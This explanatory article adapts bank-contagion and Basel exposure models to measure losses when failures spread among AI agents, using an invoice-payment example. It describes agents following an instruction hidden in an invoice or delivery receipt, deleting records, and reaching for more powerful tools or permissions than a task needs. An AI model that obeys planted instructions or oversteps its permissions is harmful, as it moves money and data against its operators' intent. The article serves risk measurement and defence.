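# Measuring exposure and loss when failures spread among AI agents

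## How contagion models count losses between banks, and how AI agents depend on each other

Financial contagion is the spread of losses from one financial institution to others through the links between them. When a bank cannot repay its debts, its lenders lose money, and those that lose enough may fail to repay their own debts. Researchers have simulated this process for several decades, and their models are used in stress tests, which estimate how well a banking system would withstand a given shock.

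Like banks, AI agents depend on each other. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, acting on other systems or passing work to other agents. An *agent network* is a set of agents, with the models, tools and services they rely on, linked wherever one uses another's output. A failure in one agent can spread to others along these links, and people who study bank risk have begun to apply their mathematics to this problem. For banks, most of the inputs to that mathematics come from contracts and accounts, but it is not at all clear where the inputs for agents would come from.

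### The balance sheet and the credit-loss identity

A balance sheet lists what a bank owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities). Contagion models split each side in two. Loans to other banks in the network are interbank assets, and everything else the bank owns, such as bonds and shares, is an outside asset; the debts divide the same way. Subtract the liabilities from the assets and what remains is the bank's equity, or net worth. Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, a review of the field, writes this as an identity:

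interbank assets + outside assets = interbank liabilities + outside liabilities + net worth

A bank's debts do not shrink when its assets lose value, so the loss first reduces its net worth. A bank with assets of 65 and debts of 50 has a net worth of 15, and it can lose 15 before its own lenders lose anything. Interbank loans link the banks' balance sheets, because a loan of 60 is an asset of 60 for the lender and a liability of 60 for the borrower.

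An *exposure* is the amount one party stands to lose if another specific party fails. For a plain unsecured loan, it is the sum outstanding. Supervisors use a slightly wider figure, exposure at default, which adds what the borrower will probably draw from unused credit lines before it fails.

*Default* means failure to pay a debt in full. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international rules on bank capital, a borrower is in default once the bank thinks the borrower is unlikely to pay in full unless the bank seizes collateral, or once the borrower is more than 90 days late on a material debt. Contagion models mostly use a cruder test and treat a bank as in default when its net worth reaches zero. Caccioli notes that this is a proxy, since a debtor technically defaults when it misses a payment.

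After a default, the creditor usually recovers part of its claim. The recovery rate is the share recovered, and *loss given default* is the share lost. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, a chapter of the rules for banks that rate their own borrowers, sets loss given default at 45% for senior unsecured claims on banks and 75% for subordinated claims, which are repaid after senior ones. Banks that estimate loss given default themselves must measure economic loss, which includes the costs of collecting the debt and waiting for the money.

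The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) puts the pieces together in one line:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The probability of default is for one year. If a bank has lent 60 to another bank that has a 1% chance of defaulting, and would lose 45% of the loan if it did, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.45 × 60 = 0.27. The lender loses either nothing or about 27 on such a loan, and 0.27 is the average over many similar loans and years. Banks cover that average with interest and provisions, and hold capital for worse years.

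This identity relies on a record of past defaults, and the BIS text requires at least five years of observations behind an estimate of default probability. It also counts only the first lender's loss. The Basel Committee chose a formula in which the capital for a loan depends on that loan alone, whatever else the lender holds, because the alternative was too complex for most banks and supervisors. Network models estimate what the lender's own creditors lose as a result.

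### Clearing: one loss, three banks

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out what every bank in a network would pay if all of them had to settle at the same time. Creditors come before owners, owners never have to pay in more than the bank has, and creditors of equal rank share in proportion to what the bank owes them. The difficulty is circularity. What A can pay may depend on what B pays A, which may depend on what A pays B. Write *D*ᵢ for bank *i*'s total debt, *e*ᵢ for its outside assets, *p*ᵢ for what it actually pays, and *s*ⱼᵢ for the fraction of bank *j*'s debt that it owes to *i*. Then each bank's payment has to satisfy

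*p*ᵢ = min( *D*ᵢ , *e*ᵢ + Σⱼ *s*ⱼᵢ *p*ⱼ )

Under these equations, a bank pays its debts in full if it can and otherwise hands over everything it has, including what other banks pay it. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a set of payments satisfying all the equations always exists and is unique under mild conditions. They also gave an efficient algorithm for finding it.

An example with three banks shows how a contagion model counts losses. Bank A has outside assets of 100 and owes 60 to B and 40 to C. B has outside assets of 5 and owes 50 to C. C has no debts and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no outside assets. Then A's outside assets fall from 100 to 70.

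A has 70 to meet debts of 100, so it pays 70% of each debt, which is 42 of the 60 it owes B and 28 of the 40 it owes C. With its own 5, B then has 47 to meet its debt of 50 to C, and it pays C all 47.

| Bank | Net worth before | Receives | Pays | Net worth after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 42 | 47 | 0 | 15 |
| C | 90 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 15 |
| Total | 105 | | | 75 | 30 |

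A's owners lose nothing because A had no net worth. B receives 18 less than it should, absorbs 15 of that, and passes on 3. C loses 15, of which 12 comes directly from A and 3 through B. Together, B and C lose 30, which equals the fall in A's outside assets. A loss is *conserved* when the shares borne by each party add up to the original shock, as they do here.

The total loss of net worth would be 30 whatever the pattern of debts between the banks. A bank's net worth after clearing equals its outside assets, plus what it receives, minus what it pays. Across the whole network the payments cancel, because every payment one bank makes is one that another receives. Total net worth therefore equals total outside assets, and both fall by 30. (If A also owed money to people outside the network, they would bear part of the 30.) The cancelling only works for net worth. Adding up unpaid debts instead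 would give 33, because the 3 that B fails to pay is part of the 30 that A failed to pay and would be counted twice.

Conservation no longer holds when default itself costs money. Rogers and Veraart (2013), in *Failure and rescue in an interbank network*, extended the clearing model to include such costs, which arise when a failing bank has to call in its loans. If winding up A used up 7 of its remaining 70, B and C would lose 37 between them instead of 30.

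### Failures in sequence, and distress before default

*Interbank Exposures* (Furfine, 1999) simulates how one bank's failure could spread to others. Each of the failed bank's lenders loses a fixed percentage of its exposure, and any lender whose loss exceeds its capital fails too. Those failures impose losses on further lenders, and the process repeats until a round produces no new failures. Furfine identified overnight loans among 719 American commercial banks from payment records of February and March 1998, and tried two loss rates that earlier bank failures suggested, 40% and 5%. A bank with capital of 15 that has lent 100 to the failed bank would lose 40 and fail at the first rate, but lose 5 and survive at the second. At 40%, the failure of the largest borrower brought down between two and six other banks, which together held at most about 0.8% of commercial banking assets. At 5% it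 brought down none, and at 100% it brought down no more than 21. Furfine regarded these results as a lower bound, since overnight loans made up only about 14% of the interbank exposures in the banks' reports.

Furfine's method assumes a loss rate, whereas a clearing model calculates it. In the example above, the calculated rates were 30% on claims against A and 6% on claims against B. Furfine's procedure does not require total losses to match the initial shock, so the total depends on the assumed rate. If the rate is 40% for the same three banks, B fails and loses its 15, while C loses 16 on A and then 20 on B, for a total of 51 from a shock of 30. If the rate is 5%, B and C lose 5 between them. A sequential model with a fixed recovery rate is still usable, and Furfine's 40% included the cost of resolving a failed bank, which is a real extra loss.

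According to Caccioli, studies that apply this kind of model to real interbank networks typically find little contagion, which sits oddly with how worried regulators become when a large bank is in trouble. One possible explanation is that losses spread before anyone defaults. A loan to a weakened bank is worth less than a loan to a healthy one, even if every payment so far has arrived on time. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, built a measure on this idea, and Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, later derived a more general version from the balance-sheet identity. The rule is linear: if a borrower loses 10% of its net worth, its lenders write down their loans to it by 10%. For a lender with a net worth of 15 and a loan of 60, that write-down is 6, or 40% of its own net worth, and its lenders write down their claims in turn. With *h*ᵢ for the fraction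 of its original net worth that bank *i* has lost, *A*ᵢⱼ for its loan to *j* and *E*ᵢ for its original net worth, the update at each step is

*h*ᵢ(*t*+1) = min[ 1 , *h*ᵢ(*t*) + Σⱼ (*A*ᵢⱼ / *E*ᵢ) × ( *h*ⱼ(*t*) − *h*ⱼ(*t*−1) ) ]

where the sum leaves out banks that had already defaulted by the previous step. The ratios *A*ᵢⱼ / *E*ᵢ form a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue (a single number that measures how strongly repeated rounds magnify a disturbance) settles what happens next. Below one, each round of write-downs is eventually smaller than the last and the shock dies out. Above one, even a small shock grows until at least one bank defaults.

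DebtRank does not conserve losses, by design, so the total can grow as distress spreads. When the 2012 version was applied to 22 institutions that borrowed heavily from the US Federal Reserve during the financial crisis, an initial 10% loss for every institution grew to a total of between 22% and 65%, depending on the period. That version let each bank pass on distress only once, to avoid counting the same impact repeatedly around a loop of loans. Bardoscia and colleagues showed that this can understate losses, and allowed further rounds. For 183 listed European banks, they found that a 0.5% fall in outside assets led to losses three times the direct effect in normal periods and six times during the crisis. Those multiples depend partly on the linear rule. Caccioli describes a later, non-linear variant in which small losses at a borrower need not grow at its lenders. How quickly real lenders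 mark down a shaky loan seems to be an open question.

### A payment department run by agents

Suppose a manufacturer pays its suppliers through four agents. The first reads each invoice that arrives by email and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. The second compares these details with the purchase order and either approves the invoice or sends it to a person. The third instructs the company's bank to pay. The fourth adds up the payments and writes a weekly cash forecast for the finance director. Each agent after the first depends on the one before it, all four depend on the same hosted language model, and the second and third also depend on the same supplier database. These dependencies are the links in the agent network.

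*Halted work* occurs when an agent can't continue, for example because the hosted model goes down on a Thursday afternoon and no invoices are processed until Friday. Of the failures here, it most resembles a bank missing a payment. It has a starting time, the agents downstream are visibly waiting, and losses grow with the delay. These may include a late fee or the effects of a supplier holding back a delivery. The halt can also cost nothing if no payment was due before Monday.

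On another day, the first agent reads an invoice for 1,200.00 as 12,000. The output has the right format and the purchase order left the price open, so the second agent approves it. The third pays 12,000, and the fourth puts 12,000 in the forecast. This is a *silent failure*, a wrong output that an agent passes on as if it were correct. Every agent finishes its task, and every log records a success. Banking has hidden losses too, but a lender that is owed 60 finds out on the due date if the bank doesn't repay it. The agents also copied the error in full to both the payment and the forecast, whereas B and C divided a single shortfall of 30 between them.

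A *harmful action* is one that does damage directly. The third agent might follow an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice and send money to the fraudster's account, or it might delete half the supplier database while trying to remove duplicates. How much damage it can do depends on the agent's *reach*, which is everything its action can affect, such as records, accounts or services. Many writers call this its "blast radius". The damage can be large even if no other agent passes anything on, and those harmed, such as a supplier whose records were deleted, may have no agents of their own.

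One incident can include more than one of these. The misread invoice began as a silent failure and ended with 10,800 leaving the company's account. If the finance director then switches the agents off to investigate, work also stops.

The agents own no assets and have no net worth, so they lose nothing themselves, and the network has no buffer of 15 to absorb part of a loss before it reaches the next party. The closest equivalent is the second agent's check, which either catches the error on a given invoice or lets all of it through, whereas net worth reduces a loss by a fixed amount. The losses fall on the manufacturer, its suppliers and perhaps its bank or insurer, none of which is a node in the network as described.

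### Four roles to fill

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who both work in the US Federal Reserve System, adapt the credit-loss identity to agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They replace its three banking terms with the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its blast radius, and the product is the expected harm for a single agent. They describe their numerical parameters as illustrative and calibration to real data as the central open problem. The third factor differs in meaning from the banking one, because a blast radius belongs to one agent while an exposure belongs to a pair, such as B and A. Knowing everything the payment agent can damage therefore does not show how much the forecast depends on that agent.

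A network model needs an exposure figure for each pair of banks or agents. In the example, B's exposure to A was 60 because that was the amount in the loan contract. Banking researchers often cannot see such contracts. Bardoscia and colleagues had only each bank's total lending and borrowing and had to reconstruct the individual loans statistically, and Battiston and colleagues used shareholdings as a proxy. Still, the true figures existed, and the banks involved knew them. No contract states how much the manufacturer would lose through its payment agent if the reading agent failed. That loss depends on the invoice and on whether the payment agent catches the mistake.

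Every model above needs a rule for when a bank has defaulted, if only to determine when to stop counting its further losses. Applying these models to AI agents would require a similar rule for when an agent has failed. A halted agent would count as failed under almost any rule. An agent that has misread one invoice in a thousand and handled the rest correctly is harder to classify, and nobody knows about the error when the agent passes it on.

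In the bank models, recovery was a percentage, 70% for A's creditors. The manufacturer's recovery depends on someone noticing the overpayment while the supplier can still return the money. Similarly, a deleted database can be fully restored if there is a recent backup, but otherwise some of the data may be lost permanently.

The last role is the *loss unit*, the measure in which harm is counted. B's 15 and C's 15 can simply be added because both are sums of money. The manufacturer's losses in a bad month might include 18 hours of halted work, 10,800 in overpayments and 4,000 deleted supplier records, and there is dispute over whether those three figures can be combined into one.

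## Exposure: how much depends on another agent's output

### What a loan contract supplies

In the three-bank example, B's exposure to A was 60. That number was usable for four reasons. Both banks recorded it, so a supervisor could check one bank's books against the other's. It was an amount of money, so B could compare it with its own net worth. It was available before A failed. And it was the most B could lose on the loan.

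Banking rules rely on all four. The Basel Committee's *Large exposures*, a chapter of its rules on concentrated lending, generally uses the accounting value of a claim as the exposure. A bank may not have more than 25% of its Tier 1 capital (the core of its net worth) exposed to one counterparty. It must also report its 20 largest exposures to its supervisor, along with any that reach 10% of that capital. If B's net worth of 15 was all Tier 1 capital, B could have lent A at most 3.75, and A's failure could not have made B insolvent. Nobody could enforce such a limit if the exposure were known only after the failure, or if the loss could exceed it.

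The cap also applies to indirect losses. C lost 3 because A's failure left B short. It would have lost this even without knowing that B had lent to A. C had claims of 40 on A and 50 on B, so it could lose at most 90 on them, whatever the other banks owed each other.

None of the main candidates for AI agents has all four properties.

| Measure | Both sides record it | In money | Available before the failure | Caps the loss |
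|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interbank loan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of work that passes through a supplier | Customer only | Once someone prices an hour of work | The share, but not the length of the outage | No |
| Reach, from a simulation | No | No | As an estimate | No |
| Value of assets in scope | For bank balances | For assets with a price | Yes, if someone has listed the permissions | For direct theft only |
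| Composite risk score | No | No | Yes | No |

### The share of work that passes through a supplier

An organisation can count how many of its tasks rely on a given supplier. To turn that share into an amount, define the exposure to a halt as

exposure = share of tasks × value of work per hour × (length of outage − time a fallback covers)

where the bracket is zero if the fallback outlasts the outage. Suppose the manufacturer sends 40% of its invoices to an outside document-reading service, and its invoice processing as a whole is worth $500 an hour. The service goes down for six hours, and for the first two a backup program reads the invoices instead. The exposure is 40% × $500 × (6 − 2) hours = $800.

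The manufacturer can get the 40% from its own records, but the company that runs the service sees only the invoices it receives and cannot tell what share of the total they are. The $500 is harder to estimate because someone has to decide what an hour of processed invoices is worth. The formula then treats every hour alike, although a twenty-minute halt that runs past a payment deadline can cost more than a four-hour halt that does not.

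Counting the tasks that cannot finish without another agent's output is a safer way to measure exposure than counting calls or spending. An agent that looks up suppliers in a database may do a tiny part of the work on each invoice, but if no payment can go out without that lookup, 100% of payments depend on it.

The formula sets no upper limit on exposure, because nobody knows in advance how long an outage will last. With a twelve-hour outage, the same exposure would be $2,000. Before an outage, the manufacturer knows only the rate, which is $200 for each hour that the fallback does not cover. That is enough for a stress test, in which the tester chooses the length of the outage.

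Bank supervisors also use dependency shares, but only to decide whether a bank must add two exposures together. Under the large-exposure rules, a bank must treat two borrowers as one if the failure of either would probably bring down the other. One sign of this is that half or more of one firm's yearly receipts or spending is with the other. The bank can still treat them separately if it shows its supervisor that the dependent firm could find other partners in time. Like the halt formula, this test uses a share and a fallback, but the exposure amounts still come from the loans.

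The formula also leaves out every failure that doesn't stop work. The misread invoice didn't stop any work, so its exposure by this measure was zero, even though it caused a loss of 10,800.

### Reach

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, calculate reach for software repairs. Their system, GuardedAct, looks after a web application made up of many small services that call each other. When one of them breaks, a language model proposes repairs, such as restarting a service or diverting its traffic, and GuardedAct estimates how much trouble each repair would cause elsewhere before carrying any of them out. For a repair *a*, the estimate is

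*B*(*a*) = Σₛ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s* | *a*)

The sum runs over the services within three steps of the repaired one in the dependency graph. The weight *w*(*s*) is the request rate of service *s* on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*(*s* | *a*) is the estimated probability that the repair will degrade *s*.

GuardedAct gets the probabilities from a simulation. It builds a simplified copy of the application, replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the repair and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds. A service counts as degraded while its error rate is more than five percentage points above the earlier level, or while its 99th-percentile response time is over 50% longer than before. The "probability" is the fraction of the 60 seconds that the service spends degraded. If three services with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 are degraded for 15, 30 and 60 seconds, *B* is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20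 = 0.70.

That 0.70 is a traffic-weighted share of one minute. It reflects how long the trouble lasts more than how likely it is, and traffic is a poor measure of value. A service that releases payments may handle few requests and so get a low weight, even if a minute of trouble there is expensive.

Cai and colleagues do not need an amount, because they only have to choose between repairs. A second score decides whether a repair runs automatically:

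rollback confidence = 1 − (*B* / largest *B* among the candidate repairs) × (1 − reversibility)

A repair runs if it scores at least 0.6, and otherwise goes to a person. For the candidate with the largest *B*, the ratio is 1 and the score equals the reversibility, which Cai and colleagues set at 0.10 for a restart and 0.90 for undoing a configuration change. A restart with the largest *B* therefore goes to a person, while undoing a configuration change would run, whether that *B* is 0.07 or 7. In 500 trials with deliberately introduced faults, the full system degraded 5.2% of previously healthy services, compared with 25.6% when the model's repairs ran unchecked. The full system also passed 35% of repairs to people, so the improvement isn't due to the formula alone.

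A network model could still use the individual terms that GuardedAct adds up, since each one links the repaired service to one dependent service, just as a loan links two banks. With dollars per minute in place of traffic weights, each term would estimate the loss for one pair. The estimate would not be an upper limit, though, because the simulation stops after a minute and three steps. Cai and colleagues chose three steps because effects further out made up less than 2% of the degradation in a pilot study. Slowdowns may well fade like this, but the misread invoice reached the cash forecast at its full size.

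Other papers use "blast radius" for quite different quantities, so a figure is close to meaningless without its formula. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) takes each point where an attacker might gain control, multiplies the probability of that happening by the summed weights of every service reachable from there, and adds up the results. Every reachable service counts in full, and one that an attacker could reach from three places counts three times, which overstates the loss if several break-ins happen together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) uses the term for a distance between two actions in a company's tree of resources. Reading one record and deleting the whole database are zero apart because both concern the same resource, and the paper warns that the distance does not measure severity.

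### The value of assets in scope

Nagaraj and Lee count an agent's reach in records, accounts, systems or dollars. A count in dollars is the closest to an interbank exposure. Suppose the payment agent's account holds $500,000. The manufacturer and its bank both record the balance and know it in advance, and without an overdraft a fraudster can't take more than that. This cap applies only to the theft itself, not to what follows if suppliers go unpaid. The 4,000 supplier records have no such cap, and they have a price only if someone, such as an insurer, has put one on them.

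On a normal day the agent might pay out $50,000, so the exposure could be that amount, the whole $500,000, or something in between. Banks have the same problem with credit lines, because a borrower may draw the unused part before defaulting. If a firm may borrow up to 100 and has drawn 50, the Basel Committee's standard rules add 40% of the undrawn part to the drawn part, which gives an exposure of 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 70. For lines that the bank can cancel at any time, they add 10%, which gives 55. These percentages are called credit conversion factors.

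Nagaraj and Lee propose a *capability conversion factor* for agents. Under stress, and above all under attack, permissions that an agent never normally uses can come into play, as can tools it has lying idle and ways of gaining further privileges. The factor converts this dormant capability into exposure. Written out like a credit line, the idea is

stressed exposure = assets used in normal work + conversion factor × further assets within reach

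With a factor of 40%, the payment agent's exposure would be $50,000 + 0.4 × $450,000 = $230,000. Nagaraj and Lee do not estimate the factor. For groups of agents, they use a simpler formula that multiplies the full reach by a weight that rises with stress. In one simulation of single agents, they assume that an attack makes the blast radius 2.5 times as large.

Banks can estimate their factor from records of firms that failed. Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2009), in *EAD Calibration for Corporate Credit Lines*, used 4,289 defaulted credit lines from Spain's central credit register. On average, firms went on to draw 59.6% of the undrawn part of their lines. The average was 48% when measured one year before default and 76% when measured five years before, since a firm close to failure has often drawn much of its line already. One year before default, it was 31% for lines with collateral and 52%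 for lines without. Three earlier studies of North American borrowers found averages of 39%, 43% and just over 60%, so the factor is uncertain even in banking.

The factor also depends on the type of stress. According to *A Case for AXI* (2025), which argues for a new interest-rate benchmark, firms had drawn only 29% of $1.9 trillion in business credit lines at the end of 2019. They drew more when the pandemic began in March 2020, but not when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. An agent's factor would presumably also differ between, say, a fraudulent invoice and a stolen password.

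For agents, researchers have mostly measured how much access goes unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities, the accounts that people and programs use to act on cloud systems, used only 1% of their permissions. That leaves 99% unused, compared with 71% for the credit lines, although the first figure is a share of permissions rather than money.

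Agents use some of the excess even without an attack. The same paper cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 language-model agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. In *SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on "skills" for agents, 7,033 of 16,743 test tasks (42%) led to actions that went beyond what the task required.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how long unneeded permissions stay available to an agent. Its unit, the capability-step, is one permission that the agent could use at one step where it doesn't need it. For example, an agent might read a file, change a setting and send a message, with a different permission needed for each step. If it holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unneeded permissions at each of three steps, for a total of 6 capability-steps. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and then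 keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires after its step, the total is zero. Across 12 scripted workflows, these three policies averaged 26, 13 and 0 capability-steps, while giving the agent every permission in its domain averaged 117. The measure counts permission to read a file the same as permission to move money, unless someone assigns weights.

Yu and colleagues also ran a nearly direct test of conversion. A small language model, Qwen2 7B, handled a mail task. After it sent the approved message, it received a delivery receipt with a planted request to send another message to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs in which the agent still had permission to send, a conversion factor of 100%, and in none of the three runs in which the permission had expired. One workflow and one small model are weak evidence, but there is a reason to expect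 high values. An attacker has little reason to leave 60% of an account untouched, whereas a struggling firm draws the cash it needs. A conversion factor of 40% may therefore not make sense for a single permission, which the attacker can either use or not. A fraction makes sense only as an average over many permissions or incidents.

### Scores that rank agents

Several proposals combine such factors into a score. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, designed one for banks that keep an inventory of their AI agents. Each agent starts with an inherent risk score:

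0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The tool score has a ceiling of 20, so the maximum is 38. When an agent fails its tests, every agent downstream of it is blocked from running. A downstream agent's score then rises by 15 points for each failed agent upstream of it and by 5 points for each blocked one. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated an inventory of 17 agents in which the one that executes trades fails and six others are blocked. These are three of the six, with one agent that the failure did not touch:

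| Agent | Inherent score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit-breach alerting | 16.4 | 15 + 5 | 36.4 |
| Position limit monitor | 20.0 | 15 | 35.0 |
| Reporting formatter | 4.8 | 15 + 5 + 5 | 29.8 |
| Capital reporter | 29.0 | 0 | 29.0 |

The reporting formatter ranks above the capital reporter because it sits at the end of a longer chain. Its penalty would be the same whether it took one of its figures or all of them from upstream agents. The ranking also depends on the penalty sizes, which are design choices. With 3 points for a blocked agent instead of 5, limit-breach alerting would score 34.4 and drop below the position limit monitor. The points have no unit, so adding 36.4 and 35.0 would not give a loss.

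Narayanan and Nagaraj block an agent that passes its own tests if any agent upstream of it has failed, regardless of the score. They call the list of agents blocked because of a failure its blast radius. This list is probably more useful to a network model than the score, since it shows which pairs of agents could have an exposure above zero.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) scores resources instead of agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score gives 40% weight to how many people or systems an action affects, 40% to how hard it is to undo and 20% to the sensitivity of the data. A production database scores 0.88, sending an external email 0.78 and a calendar entry 0.14. The scores are meant to limit what agents may delegate to each other, and a ranking is enough for that purpose because the accompanying security proof requires only that the scores stay consistent along a chain of delegation.

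### Why the price of a service does not cap the loss

The price of a service doesn't measure the customer's exposure, even though it appears in the contract, in money, and on both sides' books. Suppose the reading service charges five cents an invoice, misreads one, and the manufacturer loses $10,800. A lender can lose only the amount it lent, but a customer's loss depends on what it does with the service's output. The price doesn't reflect this, since the service charges five cents whether the invoice is for $12 or $1.2 million. The contract may also limit the compensation that the supplier has to pay, but this caps the supplier's loss and leaves the rest with the customer.

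Banks already separate price from exposure when they sell guarantees. A bank might charge a fee of 1 to guarantee a debt of 100, and the Basel Committee's rules count the full 100 as exposure. That amount is written into the guarantee. The manufacturer has no such figure, but it could set one, for example by requiring a person to approve any payment above $5,000. The misread invoice for $12,000 would then have gone to a person, and no single unapproved payment could cost more than $5,000. The limit would not cap the total, so two hundred misread invoices at $5,000 each could still cost $1 million.

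### Dependencies that nobody records

The reading service may pass difficult scans to another company's model, and that company may rent its computers from a third. The manufacturer's contract names only the reading service. Narayanan and Nagaraj's inventory has the same gap, because it includes only the dependencies declared in each agent's configuration file. They point out that agents choose tools and delegate work while they run, so an agent's behaviour can depend on other agents that it did not set up and has no record of. Cai and colleagues assume a complete dependency graph, but concede that this may not hold where services change quickly. In their formula a missing link adds nothing to the sum, so gaps in the graph can only make the estimate too low.

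Banks also have hidden connections and must look for them. Once a bank's exposure to one counterparty exceeds 5% of its Tier 1 capital, the large-exposure rules require it to check for others that depend economically on that counterparty. The FSI's *Large exposures standard* (2022), a summary for the Bank for International Settlements, explains that banks must also count exposures they hold through a fund or securitisation. But missing a link is less serious for a lender, because its maximum loss stays the same. If C had not known about B's loan to A, it might have misjudged its chance of losing money, but the most it could lose was still 90. The manufacturer has no such maximum, so a supplier it doesn't know about can change both the chance of a loss and its size. A hidden connection can even change the $800 in the halt formula. If the backup program turns out to run on the same hosted model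 as the service it replaces, it covers none of the six hours, and the exposure is $1,200.

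## Default: when an agent counts as having failed

An exposure becomes a loss only when the other party fails. For a bank loan, the Basel 90-day rule sets the date of the failure, and anyone with the contract and the payment record can check it. The 90-day threshold is a convention, but everybody uses it. The other Basel test, whether the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely, leaves more room for judgement.

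The rule also doesn't depend on how much anyone loses. A borrower can default and later repay in full, so the credit-loss identity has separate terms for default and loss. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for agents in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They define a failure mode as the mechanism by which a system can fail, and a risk as that mechanism together with its probability and the severity of its consequences. So misreading the invoice for 1,200 as 12,000 is a failure even if the supplier returns the money the same afternoon.

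### Halts, wrong outputs and breaches of authority

A halt is the easiest failure to define. A monitor sends the agent a request and records a timeout if no answer arrives within, say, 60 seconds. Until then, a slow agent and a halted one look the same, so the 60-second limit is a convention, like the 90 days. The cause of a halt can be just as easy to find. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), a study of how to locate agents' errors, excluded runs that failed only because a call to an outside service timed out, since the failed step was obvious.

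Identifying a wrong output requires a reference, meaning a correct answer to compare it with. For the misread invoice, the reference is what a careful person would read on the page. A company that had such a reading for every invoice wouldn't need the agent, so in practice it checks a sample or waits for a complaint. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that wrong runs often finish without a hard error signal. Even with a reference, some cases remain unsettled, and several AI models that judged the same final responses against the same correct answers sometimes disagreed about what had failed. A judge can, for example, wrongly pass a run because the correct answer appears somewhere in its record.

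A wrong output can also be dated in more than one way. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the step at which a failure becomes observable from the earlier step that decided it. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring part of the time between the two. In their example, a forecasting agent reads 10.5K on a chart as 105K, and other agents then order materials, book overtime and hire trucks. The "time to discovery" is how long a manager takes to trace the problem back to the chart. If the misreading happened on a Monday, the failure might not become observable until a supplier phoned the manufacturer three weeks later.

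An action outside the agent's authority comes closest to having a legal definition, because someone wrote down what the agent may do. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), for example, counts a travel agent's proposal to spend more than its budget as a failure, even if a guard blocks the purchase. Loan covenants are similar. They set conditions such as a ceiling on total debt, and a borrower that breaks one can be in default without having missed a payment. But under this test the 12,000 payment is not a failure, because the payment agent had permission to make it.

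| Event | What settles it | When the answer is available | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late loan payment | The contract and the payment record | After 90 days | Weak borrowers that still pay on time |
| Halted agent | A clock | When the timeout expires | Anything the agent does wrong while running |
| Wrong output | A correct answer | When someone makes the comparison | Errors in outputs nobody checks |
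| Action outside authority | A written permission | At once, if a guard checks every action | Damage done with permission |

### Crash faults and arbitrary faults

Engineers who build systems out of many computers have long made a related distinction between crash faults, in which a component stops and sends nothing more, and arbitrary faults, in which it keeps running and may send anything. That includes plausible wrong answers and different answers to different recipients. Arbitrary faults are also called Byzantine faults, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan when some of them may be traitors. Despite the name, the term covers accidental faults as well as malicious ones.

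The distinction matters because guarding against arbitrary faults takes more copies of a component than guarding against crashes. Surviving *f* crashes takes *f* + 1 copies, since any answer that arrives is correct. To outvote *f* arbitrary faults, the recipient needs 2*f* + 1 copies. If the copies must agree among themselves using messages that nobody can authenticate, they need 3*f* + 1. For a single fault, the three cases require two, three and four copies respectively.

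An agent that halts has a crash fault. The agent that misread the invoice has an arbitrary fault, though a fairly mild one, because it passed the same wrong amount to everyone. Bank default in a clearing model is closer to a crash, because creditors can see the shortfall. A contagion model that starts from a publicly known default is therefore easier to apply to halted agents than to agents that keep working with a wrong number.

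Voting is also harder with agents. It works best when correct copies give identical answers, but two agents can word the same correct answer differently. Voting assumes, too, that no more than *f* copies fail at once, which is doubtful when they all run on the same model.

### The per-step failure rate

A bank's probability of default covers a year. For an agent, a more natural period is one run, from the start of a task until a person reviews the result. Nagaraj and Lee build the probability for a run from a per-step rate *h*, the chance that a single consequential step, such as a tool call that moves money, is a harmful action. If *h* is constant and the steps are independent, the agent gets through *T* steps without a harmful action with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. Therefore

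probability of at least one harmful action = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, *T* is 12, and *h* for financial harm is 0.004 in a normal run and 0.18 in a run under attack. The formula gives 4.7% for the normal run and 91% for the run under attack. They expect real values to be hard to estimate, because harmful actions are rare and attackers change their methods.

Nagaraj and Lee also write that doubling *T* raises this probability "super-linearly at small *h*", or in other words faster than in proportion. Their formula implies the opposite. If *P* is the probability over *T* steps, then the chance of getting through 2*T* steps cleanly is (1 − *P*)², and the probability over 2*T* steps is

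1 − (1 − *P*)² = 2*P* − *P*²

This is never more than 2*P*. Doubling the number of steps from 12 to 24 raises a probability of 4.7% to 9.2%, and one of 91% to 99%. When *h* is small, the probability grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, but always slightly less.

Risk can still grow faster than *T* if *h* rises during the run. This is plausible because Reid and colleagues note that agents may forget earlier instructions or lose track of the objective as an interaction goes on. If *h* were 0.004 for the first 12 steps and 0.008 for the next 12, the probability over all 24 would be 13.5%, nearly three times the probability over the first 12.

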